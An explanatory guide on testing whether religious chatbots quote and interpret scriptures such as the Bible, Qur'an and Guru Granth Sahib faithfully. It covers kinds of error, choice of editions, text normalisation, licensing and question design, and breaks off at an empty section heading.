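# Testing whether scripture chatbots quote and interpret sacred texts faithfully

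## What scripture chatbots do and how they go wrong

A scripture chatbot is a chatbot built or used to answer religious questions from a canonical text. A canonical text is one that a religious community treats as authoritative, such as the Qur'an, the Bible, the Talmud or the Guru Granth Sahib (the Sikh scripture). The chatbot's answers usually combine quotations from the text with explanations of what they mean or require, and a test has to check both.

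Raihan Khan, a 20-year-old student in Kolkata, launched QuranGPT, an early scripture chatbot, on the first day of Ramadan in 2023. Heavy traffic crashed it within seven hours, according to Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?* Bible Chat, a Christian app, has since passed 30 million downloads, according to a New York Times figure cited in *Millions turn to AI chatbots for spiritual guidance and confession*. The Japan Times mentions Deen Buddy for Muslims and Vedas AI for Hindus. Religious apps may run on general-purpose models. Text With Jesus, another app in the same article, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.

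Many people ask ChatGPT instead of using a specialized app. OpenAI estimated in autumn 2026 that ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion a week. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) reports that in the year to September 2026, about 45% of the requests concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. About 22 million requests a week were about studying religious texts, where quotations matter most, and nearly half of the messages on Christianity concerned passages of the Bible. These figures don't measure accuracy, but if one in a hundred of those 22 million answers contained a bad quotation (a rate chosen only for illustration), users would receive 220,000 such answers a week.

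The breakdown leaves 14% of requests outside its five named religions, which do not include Sikhism. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asked how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about minority faiths at all. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out that some of the questions may also come from people reading about a religion other than their own. Such readers are poorly equipped to notice a wrong verse.

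### How a model writes a verse from memory

A chatbot runs on a language model, which its developers train on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good. The trained model has only these weights, with no file of the Bible to look verses up in. When a user asks for a verse, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one of the likely ones and adds it to the text, and the model runs again for the token after that. None of these steps checks the verse against a published text.

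Chatbots can often quote well-known scripture exactly. The opening chapter of the Qur'an and the twenty-third Psalm occur so many times in the training text that each word makes the next one nearly certain. Models learn a passage less well if it occurs rarely or is in a language with little text online, and then small chances of error at each token add up. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model gets each token of a thirty-token verse right with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The chance that the whole verse is right is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%, so the model would get about a quarter of such verses wrong. At 99.9% per token, the chance of getting the whole verse right rises to 97%.

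Chatbots often reproduce a scripture's style even when they get the wording of a verse wrong. A model learns the style (the vocabulary, parallel phrases and forms of address) from the whole text, but it learns the exact wording of a verse only from copies and quotations of that verse. When it has learned a verse poorly, its most probable continuation still sounds like scripture, and the answer reads as smoothly as it would if the verse were real. The model generates the reference in the same way. The standard edition of the Guru Granth Sahib has 1,430 pages, so almost any page number below that looks plausible beside an invented line.

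The model also generates each answer anew from the prompt, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, so one correct quotation is weak evidence that the next will be correct. *Millions turn to AI chatbots for spiritual guidance and confession* suggests that users may not realise answers are generated this way.

### What retrieval changes

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a set of documents and then answers from what it found. The developer splits the canonical text into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the passages closest to it, measured by shared words or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning near one another. The software adds those passages to the prompt, and the model then writes its answer. Copying a line from the prompt is much easier for the model than reconstructing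 it from its weights, so invented verses should become rarer. In agentic RAG, the model writes its own search queries and may search again based on the results before answering.

Errors can still occur at each step. The search may miss the right passage. The model may add a second verse from memory, trim the retrieved verse to fit its sentence, or explain a perfectly copied verse badly. Testers therefore need to check separately whether an answer is based on the retrieved passages. Some developers can reduce these errors by having the model output only a verse number, which ordinary software then uses to print the verse from a database. The wording is then as accurate as the database, though the model can still choose the wrong verse. A tester should find out early which design a product uses, because the likely errors differ.

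### Five kinds of error

Five errors are worth keeping apart, because a check that catches one of them can pass straight over another.

A fabricated quotation is text presented as scripture that matches no passage in the reference text, which is the edition or translation a test checks quotations against. NewsDrum's *Silicon Valley's next disruption is your scripture*, a first-person account written on behalf of the charity United Sikhs, describes a case in which prompts about Sikh scripture produced lines with page numbers, but the lines appeared in no primary or secondary Sikh source.

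An altered quotation takes a real passage and adds, drops or changes words. A user of an Ismaili web forum posted a conversation with a Christian chatbot in the thread *INTERFAITH ISSUES*. In it, someone asks for a hug and the chatbot answers with Psalm 46:1: "His arms are a refuge and strength, a very present help in trouble." The King James Version begins the verse "God is our refuge and strength", and the rest matches word for word. The chatbot changed the opening to suit the request for a hug, and a reader who half remembers the psalm would probably not notice.

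A chatbot makes a wrong attribution when it quotes a text correctly but names the wrong source. For example, it might cite "I can do all things through Christ" as Ephesians 4:13, when the line is from Philippians 4:13. Crediting one commentator with another's view is also a wrong attribution.

The fourth error is quoting a real passage accurately, with the correct citation, when it does not bear on the question. Suppose a user asks what share of an estate the Qur'an gives to a daughter, and the chatbot quotes 2:282, on writing down debts, instead of 4:11, on inheritance. The quotation would pass every check of wording and numbering. Less obvious cases are common. In the conversation about the hug, the chatbot also quoted Jeremiah 29:11, on God's plans to give hope and a future, to comfort the user about their own life. The verse comes from a letter to Judeans whom Nebuchadnezzar had deported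 to Babylon, and it follows a promise of return after seventy years. But many Christians read it as a promise to themselves, so graders from different churches could disagree on whether the quotation is out of place.

The last kind of error is attributing an interpretation to a tradition that does not hold it. For example, a user asks what the Catholic Church understands by "this is my body" in Matthew 26:26, and the chatbot replies that the bread is purely a symbol. Many Baptists read the verse this way, but the Catholic Church teaches that the bread becomes the body of Christ.

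Software can find fabricated quotations, altered quotations and wrong verse numbers by comparing the chatbot's answer with an edition of the scripture. But checking whether a passage is relevant, or whether a church teaches what the chatbot attributes to it, requires a person who knows the tradition or a written source that records its teaching. This makes it hard to summarize a chatbot's faithfulness in a single score, because the errors that are easiest to count are not clearly the ones that mislead people most.

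### Faithfulness and truth

An answer is textually faithful if its quotations and attributions match the reference text. It is doctrinally faithful if its explanation or ruling matches what a named tradition or school teaches. A chatbot can quote Matthew exactly and still misreport Catholic doctrine. It can also explain the doctrine correctly but support it with a verse it made up. This second error may be harder to catch, because a Catholic reader who agrees with the conclusion has little reason to look up the verse.

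Neither property settles whether the bread becomes the body of Christ. A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist disagree about that, but they could still give the chatbot's account of Catholic teaching the same mark, just as they could agree on what a statute provides while disagreeing on whether it is just. A test of faithfulness requires agreement only on what the tradition teaches. Accordingly, CEFE-AI (2026), a consortium of universities that builds benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for how AI systems represent faith traditions, states that it is not an arbiter of a "single truth".

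OpenAI takes a similar position. The Christian Post quotes OpenAI researchers as writing that AI "is not — and should not become — an arbiter of religious truth". ChatGPT may not always behave that way. A chatbot that gives one school's ruling without naming the school in effect favors that school, whatever its developer intends.

### The Sikh GPT case

Sikh institutions were complaining about AI-generated scripture well before they objected to any particular app. The Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), the elected body that manages historic Sikh temples in Punjab, wrote to the operators of ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other AI platforms on 1 August 2025 (Inshorts, *SGPC writes to AI platforms over 'wrong' info on Gurbani*, 2025). It had received complaints from India and abroad about wrong information on Sikh history and on Gurbani, the sacred compositions in the Guru Granth Sahib.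 The Tribune's *SGPC writes to AI platforms, raises concern over 'wrong' information on Gurbani* reports that the SGPC's president, Harjinder Singh Dhami, alleged that apps were presenting verses wrongly and that this amounted to "sacrilege". He also asked India's home minister for a policy. The recipients included image and video generators such as Midjourney and Runway, so the complaint was broader than misquotation.

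The January 2026 case involved a single app, Sikh GPT, which was on both Apple's and Google's stores and offered answers "based on the wisdom of Sri Guru Granth Sahib Ji". Harmeet Shah Singh, a journalist and the communications and advocacy director of United Sikhs in Britain, tested it with prompts on scriptural themes whose answers he could verify. According to Asia Samachar's *‘Sikh GPT’ raises alarm after inaccuracies found in Gurbani content*, he found invented lines that the app presented as Gurbani, along with errors of spelling, page reference, meaning and religious context. These include nearly all the kinds of error described above.

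On 24 January United Sikhs wrote to the Akal Takht in Amritsar, the highest seat of Sikh temporal authority. The letter asked the Akal Takht to review such platforms on behalf of the whole Sikh community, issue guidelines on the use of AI in matters of Sikh religion and, where necessary, send the people involved a notice requiring them to explain themselves. Singh also travelled from London to Delhi and made a formal submission to the Jathedar (head) of the Akal Takht, Giani Kuldeep Singh Gargajj. NewsDrum describes the submission as a warning about systems not trained on Sikh scripture. Such training would probably help, but the model would still write verses from memory, and searching the actual text addresses that problem more directly.

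The app's founder, Navjyot Gurudatta, replied that this was "an early testing and survey phase", that the answers were not meant as final guidance, and that he wanted correction from scholars. Asia Samachar's *Sikh GPT in early testing phase, says promoter* quotes his email at some length, and in the quoted parts he disputes none of the findings. His reply is a weak defence for an app that anyone could download, because a disclaimer may lower users' trust in the answers in general but doesn't help them tell which lines are invented.

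Asia Samachar's two reports give neither the prompts nor the number of answers that Singh checked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them or repeat the test on a later version. They do support the claim that the errors exist, which requires only a few examples. The issue was still current in November 2026, when Gargajj called the appearance of made-up lines of Gurbani through AI a serious challenge, according to the Punjabi-language newspaper Jagbani (2026).

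### Why a single word matters

Believers may see a chatbot's misquotation as sacrilege because of the status they give the text. Sikhs have regarded the Guru Granth Sahib as their living Guru since 1708, so a false line attributes words to the Guru that are not the Guru's. Muslims hold that the Qur'an is the direct and unaltered word of God, and many consider a translation only a rendering of its meaning, not the Qur'an itself. Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge quoted by Brewminate, worries about the effect on conduct, because Muslims derive what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden from these sources, and a model mixes together whatever its training set contained. In Jewish law, a Torah scroll with a missing or extra letter is unfit for public reading until a scribe corrects it.

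Christians are generally more relaxed about wording, since most read the Bible in translation and many own several translations. Even so, one small word can change a doctrine. Most English Bibles end John 1:1 with "the Word was God", but the Jehovah's Witnesses' translation has "a god", reflecting a dispute over whether Christ is God. In 1631 the royal printers in London left the "not" out of "Thou shalt not commit adultery", and the authorities fined them £300. A test that scores quotations by the share of matching words would still give that misprint four out of five.

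The Akal Takht policed the wording of scripture before chatbots became an issue. GS Paul reports from Amritsar that, under an earlier head, it found Thaminder Singh, a US resident, guilty of religious misconduct for allegedly distorting Gurbani and publishing copies of the scripture in print and online. It was also looking into 21 web applications whose texts of Gurbani contained grammatical errors, and the SGPC was to ensure that their managers corrected the errors within a month or faced legal action. The errors were in the stored texts rather than generated by a language model, so a RAG system that drew on one of those applications would have reproduced them exactly.

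## Choosing the reference text

A tester needs to choose an edition before checking whether a chatbot has quoted a verse exactly. In the King James Version (KJV), 1 John 5:7 names three heavenly witnesses, the Father, the Word and the Holy Ghost, and adds that "these three are one". Modern critical editions of the Greek New Testament, which scholars compile by comparing manuscripts, leave this out because almost no Greek manuscript has it. The New International Version (NIV) follows them and has only "For there are three that testify". A chatbot that quotes the longer verse is therefore accurate if the reference text is the KJV, but has added words if it is the NIV.

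### Canon and edition

The tester first has to decide which books to include. Catholic Bibles have 73 books, including Sirach, while Protestant Bibles usually have 66 and leave it out. Software that checks quotations against a Protestant text would therefore report an accurate quotation from Sirach as fabricated.

Buddhists have several canons, and parts of them have no English text. According to 84000, an organisation that translates the Tibetan canon, translators have not yet started on 30% of the Kangyur (the scriptures proper) and nearly all of the larger Tengyur (mostly commentaries and treatises). If a chatbot quotes one of these works in English, the tester has no published translation to compare it with, and has to leave the work out or ask someone who reads Tibetan. Machine translations could fill the gap, but the test would then compare one model's wording with another's.

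People who agree on which books are scripture may still use different wordings of them. Muslim scholars recognise ten readings of the Qur'an, which differ mostly in vowels and occasionally in whole words. The reading of Hafs is the most widespread, while that of Warsh is still widely used in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, according to *A computational system to handle the orthographic layer of tajwid* (2025). In the opening chapter, God is "Master (*mālik*) of the Day of Judgment" in Hafs and "King (*malik*)" in Warsh. A test that includes only the Hafs text would mark a correct Warsh quotation of this verse as altered.

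The name of an edition may still not identify the exact wording. The 1984 NIV begins Psalm 23 "The LORD is my shepherd, I shall not be in want", while the 2011 revision has "I lack nothing". Digital copies also contain errors, as the Akal Takht found in the Gurbani apps it examined. Specifying a particular file, with its source and date, is safer. IslamicEval (2025), a competition to build software that finds and corrects misquoted Islamic texts, supplied every team with the same files and allowed no others.

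### Verse and page numbers

Psalm 23 is Psalm 22 in the Greek and Latin numbering, which older Catholic Bibles such as the Douay-Rheims follow. Verse numbers shift too, because Hebrew editions often count a psalm's heading as a verse. The line that the KJV translates "they pierced my hands and my feet" is Psalm 22:16 there, 22:17 in Hebrew Bibles and 21:17 in the Greek. (Most Hebrew texts also have "like a lion" where the KJV has "they pierced", so the wording depends on the edition as well.)

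Verse numbers also differ between editions of the Bhagavad Gita, though less. *A Word-Level Digital Reader of the Prasthānatrayī with Śaṅkara's Bhāṣya* (Maharaj, 2026) counts 700 verses, but some editions open chapter 13 with an extra verse, which raises every later verse number in that chapter by one. A tester needs a table that converts between numbering systems. If the chatbot names an edition, its verse numbers should match that edition. If it names none, the fair course is to accept any system in use.

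Scholars cite the Babylonian Talmud by tractate, leaf and side, so Berakhot 2a is the front of leaf 2 in the tractate Berakhot. One side can hold several hundred words, so a checker with a correct citation still has to search for the quoted passage. The edition matters here too, because many older printings lack lines about Jesus on Sanhedrin 43a that censors removed and newer printings restore. Sikhs cite the Guru Granth Sahib by standard page number. A hymn may run over a page break, so the tester should decide beforehand whether to accept the page where the hymn begins or only the page with the quoted line.

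### Hadith wordings and grades

A hadith is a report of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or approved. It consists of a text (*matn*) and a chain of narrators (*isnad*). Sunni Muslims give most weight to six collections, and Shi'i Muslims rely mainly on others. Because several people passed on the same saying, one hadith can have many correct wordings. Al-Bukhari, who compiled the most respected of the six, begins his book with "Actions are only by intentions". Elsewhere in it, he gives the saying with "intention" in the singular, and also without "only". A tester can accept any wording in the chosen collections, or require a wording from the collection the chatbot cites.

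Scholars also grade hadiths by reliability: *sahih* (sound), *hasan* (good), *da'if* (weak) or *mawdu'* (forged). "Seek knowledge, even in China" appears in medieval collections, but many specialists call it weak or forged. A chatbot could copy it exactly from one of those collections and pass any check of its wording. A forged hadith therefore differs from a fabricated quotation, which appears in no book.

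*IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts checked chatbots' hadiths against the six collections. This check establishes whether the text exists but not whether it is sound, because only two of the six compilers, al-Bukhari and Muslim, set out to include only sound reports. The experts also did not have to verify reference numbers. *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* (IslamicEval, 2026) announces the next edition of the competition, which treats the hadith text, the chain of transmission and the claimed source as separate items. A reference file for hadith should do the same and add a column for the grade, with the name of the scholar who gave it, since scholars disagree about grades. Many scholars permit weak hadiths for encouraging good conduct but not for deriving law, so whether an unflagged weak hadith is an error may depend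 on the question.

### Normalisation and what it hides

Software compares texts by their characters, and two good copies of a verse often differ in a few. Testers therefore normalise both texts, rewriting them in a common form, before comparing them. Each normalisation step removes a kind of difference that usually doesn't matter but sometimes does.

Normalising the encoding is the least risky step. A computer can store "é" as one character or as "e" plus an accent, and normalisation converts both to the same form. Digitised Sanskrit needs more work, so Maharaj also strips invisible joining characters and symbols left over from old fonts, and rejoins words split by stray spaces. Rejoining takes some judgement because Sanskrit fuses neighbouring words (*dhūmena āvriyate* becomes *dhūmenāvriyate*). The number of words in a verse therefore depends on the editor.

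Removing punctuation before comparing texts keeps a test from counting a comma in place of a semicolon as an error, but it also hides a disputed comma in Luke 23:43. Most English Bibles have "Truly I tell you, today you will be with me in paradise", while the Jehovah's Witnesses' translation puts the comma after "today", which removes the promise of paradise that same day.

Ignoring capitals is harmless in most verses, but a chatbot could swap "LORD" and "Lord" and still pass. English Bibles conventionally print "LORD" for the divine name and "Lord" for a word meaning master. Both appear in Psalm 110:1, which begins "The LORD said unto my Lord" in the KJV.

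Arabic writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels, so a strict comparison would fail nearly every unmarked quotation from the Qur'an. But deleting all the marks before comparing would hide errors that change the meaning. In Qur'an 35:28, those of God's servants who have knowledge fear him; changing the final vowels of two words makes God fear them. Mubarak and colleagues sensibly treated a wrong mark as an error but allowed a missing one. Software can apply this rule by comparing only the marks that the chatbot supplied.

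Qur'anic spelling is a further difficulty. Printed copies use the old Uthmani spelling, which often marks a long *a* with a small alef above the line, where modern Arabic may have a full letter or nothing. In *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator*, Elnawasany (2026) deleted the small alef from the 2,290 words in the study's list, as common software does, and got the correct modern spelling for only 359. Deletion can also erase a difference between readings, because without the small alef, *mālik* in Hafs has the same letters as *malik* in Warsh.

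Elnawasany's own procedure has seven steps. It standardises the encoding, looks up words with the small alef in a list of modern spellings, removes the vowel marks, resolves any remaining small alefs, merges variant forms of alef and hamza (the sign for a glottal stop), applies further spelling rules and deletes anything that isn't Arabic. The small alef disappears from *al-rahman* ("the Merciful"), in the Qur'an's opening line, because modern spelling has no letter there, but it becomes a full alef in *al-kafirin* ("the unbelievers").

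After all seven steps, the old and modern spellings still differed in 567 of the Qur'an's 6,236 verses, or 9.1%. A tester can avoid most of the resulting false alarms by keeping both spellings and accepting a match with either. The procedure covers only the Hafs reading, and the Warsh reading would need its own word list.

Hebrew marks its vowels with dots and dashes, called pointing. Exodus 23:19 forbids boiling a young goat in its mother's milk, but without pointing, the word for "milk" in this verse looks the same as the word for "fat". Jewish law bases the separation of meat and dairy on this verse and its parallels.

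In the Guru Granth Sahib, short vowels at the ends of words are often not pronounced but mark grammar. *Sabadu* means "the Word", and *sabadi* usually means "through the Word". A routine that trims these endings to match modern Punjabi spelling would make the two identical. Traditional copies also run the words together without spaces, so the tester should delete all spaces before comparing them with modern ones. Deleting the spaces also hides where an editor divided the words, which can affect the meaning.

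To keep these steps from hiding errors, a tester can compare the texts after each step and record when they first match. A quotation that matches only after the vowel marks are removed should be checked again.

### One verse under strict and lenient matching

Suppose the reference text is Psalm 23:1 in the KJV, "The LORD is my shepherd; I shall not want." The table gives five possible answers. Its last column shows how many of the KJV's nine words each answer keeps in order, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

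| Chatbot's quotation | Strict match | Match without punctuation and capitals | KJV words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LORD is my shepherd; I shall not want. | Yes | Yes | 9 of 9 |
| The Lord is my shepherd, I shall not want. | No | Yes | 9 of 9 |
| The LORD is my shepherd, I shall not be in want. (NIV, 1984) | No | No | 9 of 9 |
| The LORD is my shepherd, I lack nothing. (NIV, 2011) | No | No | 6 of 9 |
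| The Lord is my saviour; I shall not want. (altered) | No | No | 8 of 9 |

If the tester passes every answer that keeps at least 80% of the KJV's words, the altered line passes and the current NIV fails. Lowering the threshold to 60% lets everything through. No threshold can separate the two lines, because the altered one is closer to the KJV than the NIV is. Matching strictly against several editions, after light normalisation, works better.

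Lenient matching is still useful for guessing which verse a bad quotation came from, though the guess can be wrong. Elnawasany's program first looks for a verse containing all the words of the quotation, then tries related word forms, then accepts a verse that has 60% of the words, and finally compares characters. In one trial, the input was a recitation of all four short verses of chapter 112, with *wahid* in place of *ahad* (both mean "one") in the opening line, "Say: He is God, One". All four words of the altered line occur in verse 6:19, so the program tried to match the recitation to the text starting there. When the rest didn't fit, it reported the whole recitation as verse 112:4 with ten extra words. Short quotations can be ambiguous even when they are correct, because 16.5% of the Qur'an's verses share their first four words with another verse. "O you who believe" alone opens 88 verses.

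The choice of rule can greatly change an error rate. In Gateway News' *AI’s Bible misquotes range from 15% to 60%, YouVersion CEO says*, the head of the Bible app YouVersion counts every punctuation mark as meaningful, and some of the errors behind his figures may be differences in punctuation, such as commas. A test that ignored punctuation might produce much lower rates for the same answers.

### Translations and blends

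For translated scripture, a tester can compare each quotation with the version the chatbot names. This is fair and also checks the attribution, but many answers name no version. Accepting a match with any recognised version covers those answers and suits the way most people ask, but a chatbot can then label an NIV verse "KJV" and still pass. The tester can instead specify a version in the prompt ("Quote John 3:16 from the NIV"), which makes chatbots easier to compare but tests a kind of request that ordinary users seldom make.

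A reasonable test would accept wording that matches any version on a published list. If the chatbot names a version, the test would score that label separately. It would also include a smaller set of prompts that require a particular version.

Chatbots also blend versions. When asked for John 3:16 in the NIV, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote that God gave "his one and only begotten Son". The NIV has "one and only Son" and the KJV has "only begotten Son". The Amplified Bible has "His [One and] only begotten Son", so a program that ignored brackets and checked phrase by phrase would find the blend in a real Bible, even though the rest of the Amplified verse is quite different from the model's answer.

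The whole quotation should therefore match one version. The tester should count a blend of versions as an altered quotation, since the passage is real and only the wording is wrong, but record blends separately because they may mislead readers less than other alterations. If an answer quotes one verse from the KJV and another from the NIV, each in its own quotation marks, the tester should score them as two quotations, not a blend. A translation that the chatbot made itself needs a different test, one that judges its meaning.

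### What licences allow

Many modern translations are under copyright, which limits what a developer can put in a chatbot's database and what a tester can publish. Biblica, which owns the NIV, lets people quote up to 500 verses without written permission, as long as the verses don't make up a complete book of the Bible or 25% of the work that quotes them. A dataset of short questions, each followed by its NIV verse, would probably break the 25% limit even if it contained only a few verses.

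Chatbot developers cannot use Biblica's quick licence for non-commercial apps, because it excludes any app with AI features. Under a policy in force since June 2026, Biblica (2026) allows licensees to train and evaluate AI systems on its texts, subject to their agreements. Quotations must be verbatim, but a trained model must not be able to reproduce the text outside the licensed product. A developer can meet both conditions more easily by retrieving verses from a protected database than by training a model to reproduce them.

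By contrast, the Lockman Foundation's *Permission To Quote The LSB* allows AI systems to quote up to 1,000 verses of the Legacy Standard Bible in one response, if they mark each quotation "(LSB)" and don't quote a whole book. But the general terms allow no more than 1,000 verses, about 3% of the Bible, in an electronic retrieval system. Indexing the full translation would make the quotations more accurate, but developers have to ask for permission to do it.

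Some licensing rules affect testers directly. Crossway's *Introduction to the ESV API* bars users from copying more than 500 verses of the English Standard Version. It also bars them from quoting the translation in anything published under a Creative Commons licence, which many researchers use for their datasets. Biblica forbids licensees to put its texts in public repositories. API.Bible's *What If I Want to Train AI With a Copyright Bible?* requires consent from both the platform and the rights holder before anyone trains a model on texts from its service, including texts under a Creative Commons licence. Showing verses without training on them may be allowed.

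A tester can work within such limits by publishing the questions, verse numbers, edition and normalisation code, and leaving other testers to obtain the text under their own licences. This is less of a problem for Arabic quotations, because Elnawasany built on Qur'an texts that are openly licensed for research. In English, the KJV is the obvious free choice because it is out of copyright in most countries. But it is one of the most copied books in the language, so models have probably learned it better than most modern translations. A test that used only the KJV could therefore make a chatbot look more accurate than it is.

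## Drawing up the test questions

After choosing a reference text, a tester needs questions that lead the chatbot to quote from it. Some can ask for a verse directly ("Quote Philippians 4:13"). Others should be ordinary questions that chatbots tend to answer with scripture, such as how to cope with a death in the family, because a model may invent a verse even when the user hasn't asked for one.

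### Exams, forums, indexes and logs

Exam questions are easy to mark because they come with agreed answers. ArabicMMLU, a set of 14,575 questions from school exams in eight Arab countries, includes Islamic studies among its 40 subjects. But *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) describes ArabicMMLU's religious questions as too basic to show how well a model knows Islam. Religious institutes set harder exams. Ansari is an Islamic assistant that searches the Qur'an, hadith and legal works before it answers. It scored 80% on an introductory Qur'an exam and 78% on a theology exam from Dar ul Qasim, an institute in Chicago.

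Exams cover only what a curriculum includes. Hasan, at North South University in Dhaka, took Bengali questions from a single mainstream Islamic curriculum. This keeps the answers consistent, but it hides the points on which other Muslims would answer differently.

Forums offer questions that real people needed answered. Sefaria, a free online library of Jewish texts, launched a chatbot in March 2026. Its paper *Getting Evals Right for a Jewish AI Chatbot* describes how staff prepared to test the chatbot before the launch by copying questions on Jewish law and other sensitive subjects from forums such as Nishmat and Mi Yodeya. They added general questions about Jewish texts that 400 beta testers had asked an earlier version. Since the launch, they have added user queries that the chatbot answered badly or that seemed worth watching.

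This is a good way to find failures and check that repairs have worked. It cannot show how often ordinary users get a bad answer, because the staff picked many of the questions for being difficult. Each failed question they add also makes the set harder, so the pass rate could fall even while the chatbot improves.

A complete index of a scripture lets a program pick passages at random, including ones that users rarely ask about. But the resulting questions can be unnatural, since few people ask a chatbot for the fifth verse of a particular chapter. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026) takes its questions from 35 classical Islamic works, at beginner, intermediate and advanced levels, so it covers scholarship beyond the Qur'an and hadith.

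Logs show what people actually ask. Ansari has handled more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages since June 2023, and its developers sorted a random sample of 10,000 by hand into five groups:

- understanding, which covers the Qur'an, hadith, history, theology and language
- practice, such as what is permitted or how to apply Islamic ethics to modern life
- preparing sermons, lessons and quizzes
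- support in grief, anxiety or crisis
- everything else, including greetings and feedback

People sought guidance on practice roughly as often as they sought understanding. For example, they asked what to do about anaesthesia while fasting, or how to motivate a teenager who had stopped praying. A test made up only of knowledge questions would miss these requests. Imams and teachers used Ansari heavily to prepare sermons and lessons, and a misquotation in a sermon can reach a whole congregation. There were few support conversations, but a bad answer in one could do serious harm.

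Logs have gaps too, because they contain only questions that existing users thought the product could answer. The questions come without an answer key, and many make sense only with the rest of the conversation. Logs also reveal people's beliefs and troubles, so a tester who wants to publish the questions should first remove personal details.

Experts can write questions on whatever the other sources leave out. A test published by ZMO, a research institute in Berlin, used questions that are widely debated and prone to over-generalisation. Models will probably fail such questions more often than everyday ones, so a tester who combines several sources should label each question with its source and score each source's questions separately.

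### Recognising a verse and writing one

IslamicMMLU has 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic, each with four options. There are 2,013 on the Qur'an, 4,000 on hadith and 4,000 on *fiqh* (Islamic law). Of the *fiqh* questions, 800 test which school a model favours and are left out of the score. Abdelaal and colleagues told 26 models to answer with a single letter and averaged each model's results over the three subjects. The averages ran from 39.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 93.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, which got 99.3% on the Qur'an.

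These models were available in early 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. In *IslamicMMLU Leaderboard*, Magdy (2026), one of the researchers, invited anyone to add models to the public ranking. By May 2026 Ansari was first, with 94.2% overall and 99.5% on the Qur'an. It led Gemini 3 Flash by only 0.4 percentage points and did worse on *fiqh* (87.2% against 89.1%). Ansari's own developers warn against reading much into such a small lead.

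Low scores need adjusting for guesswork. If a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random from four options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 32.4% on the Qur'an, which corresponds to a *k* of about 10%.

A high score on these multiple-choice questions doesn't show that a model can quote the Qur'an, because the model only has to rate the right option as more likely than the other three. One question is about verse 5 of Surah (chapter) al-Tariq (86:5). Its options include the right verse, "So let man consider from what he was created"; a similar verse from another surah, "He created man"; and verse 7 of the same surah. The fourth option in questions of this type is that no such verse exists, which is correct when the question gives a verse number beyond the end of the surah.

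To quote the verse, the model would have to produce every word itself. In the earlier example, a model that got each token right 99% of the time wrote only about 74% of thirty-token verses correctly. The same model could probably pick the right verse from four options almost every time, because the wrong options differ from it in several words.

The design of the Qur'an questions widens this gap. They show at most ten words of the right verse, so they never test whether a model can reproduce a long one, such as 2:282, in full. The researchers also removed the vowel marks, which can change the meaning. Another problem is that 114 of the questions ask only how many verses a surah has. DeepSeek v3.2 answered 99.1% of those correctly, but only 41.5% of the questions that asked for the text of a verse.

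The questions on hadith grades have a different weakness. For the lowest grade, forged, the researchers used lines from Arabic poems instead of forged hadiths. One question asks for the grade of "Associate with the boor, and he will treat you roughly" and includes "not a hadith" among the options. A line of poetry is probably easier to spot than a forgery composed to sound like the Prophet.

Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognize the right answer, not whether it can produce one. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* makes a similar criticism and introduces 3,810 questions that models answer in their own words.

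Multiple-choice and free-answer questions can show quite different gaps between the same models. On a leaderboard from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, SILMA-9B beat ALLaM-7B on two of four multiple-choice tasks but was about eight percentage points behind on average (53% against 62%). On free-answer tasks, which included questions about fatwas (religious rulings), SILMA-9B averaged 2.4 out of 10 and ALLaM-7B averaged 5.3. The tasks also differed in subject matter, which may explain some of the difference between formats.

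Converting a test to multiple choice can also make it easier. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic models, turned IslamicEval's quotation-checking task into a choice between correct verse, wrong verse, correct hadith and wrong hadith. A model that could distinguish verses from hadiths by style but could not check their accuracy would get about half the questions right by guessing between the remaining two options.

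Multiple choice is still a useful first check because software can mark thousands of answers at almost no cost, and a model that cannot recognise a verse is unlikely to quote it correctly. For models that pass, the tester can use the same verses in multiple-choice questions, requests to quote the verse, and ordinary questions that the verse answers. Comparing the results shows how much the multiple-choice scores overstate the model's ability to quote.

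### Language and wording

A test in one language may not predict how a chatbot performs in another. IslamicMMLU is entirely in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, but many Arabs write to chatbots in dialect. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2026) reports that 19 models' scores varied substantially between dialects. Its questions concern academic and professional subjects, so the effect on religious questions could differ in size.

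A tester should vary the language of the question separately from that of the quotation. A user in Dhaka may ask in Bengali and want the verse in Arabic with a Bengali translation, and the chatbot could get only one of them right. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues) covers Islamic rulings in both Arabic and English, which allows a direct comparison. For other languages, it is better to have native speakers write the questions, because translated ones may not sound like what a user would type.

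Small changes in wording also matter. Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, tested 46 models and found that adding "according to Christianity" to questions about ethics changed the scores significantly. Users of a Bible app may leave those words out because they seem unnecessary there, so the test should include both versions of such questions.

Testers should also read the exact prompts their software sends. The first version of Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard for Arabic models, had a bug that left the passages for some questions out of the prompts. Fixing it changed the scores only slightly. The same bug could be more serious in a test of how well a chatbot explains a given passage, because the model would have to rely on its memory of the text.

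### Famous and rare passages

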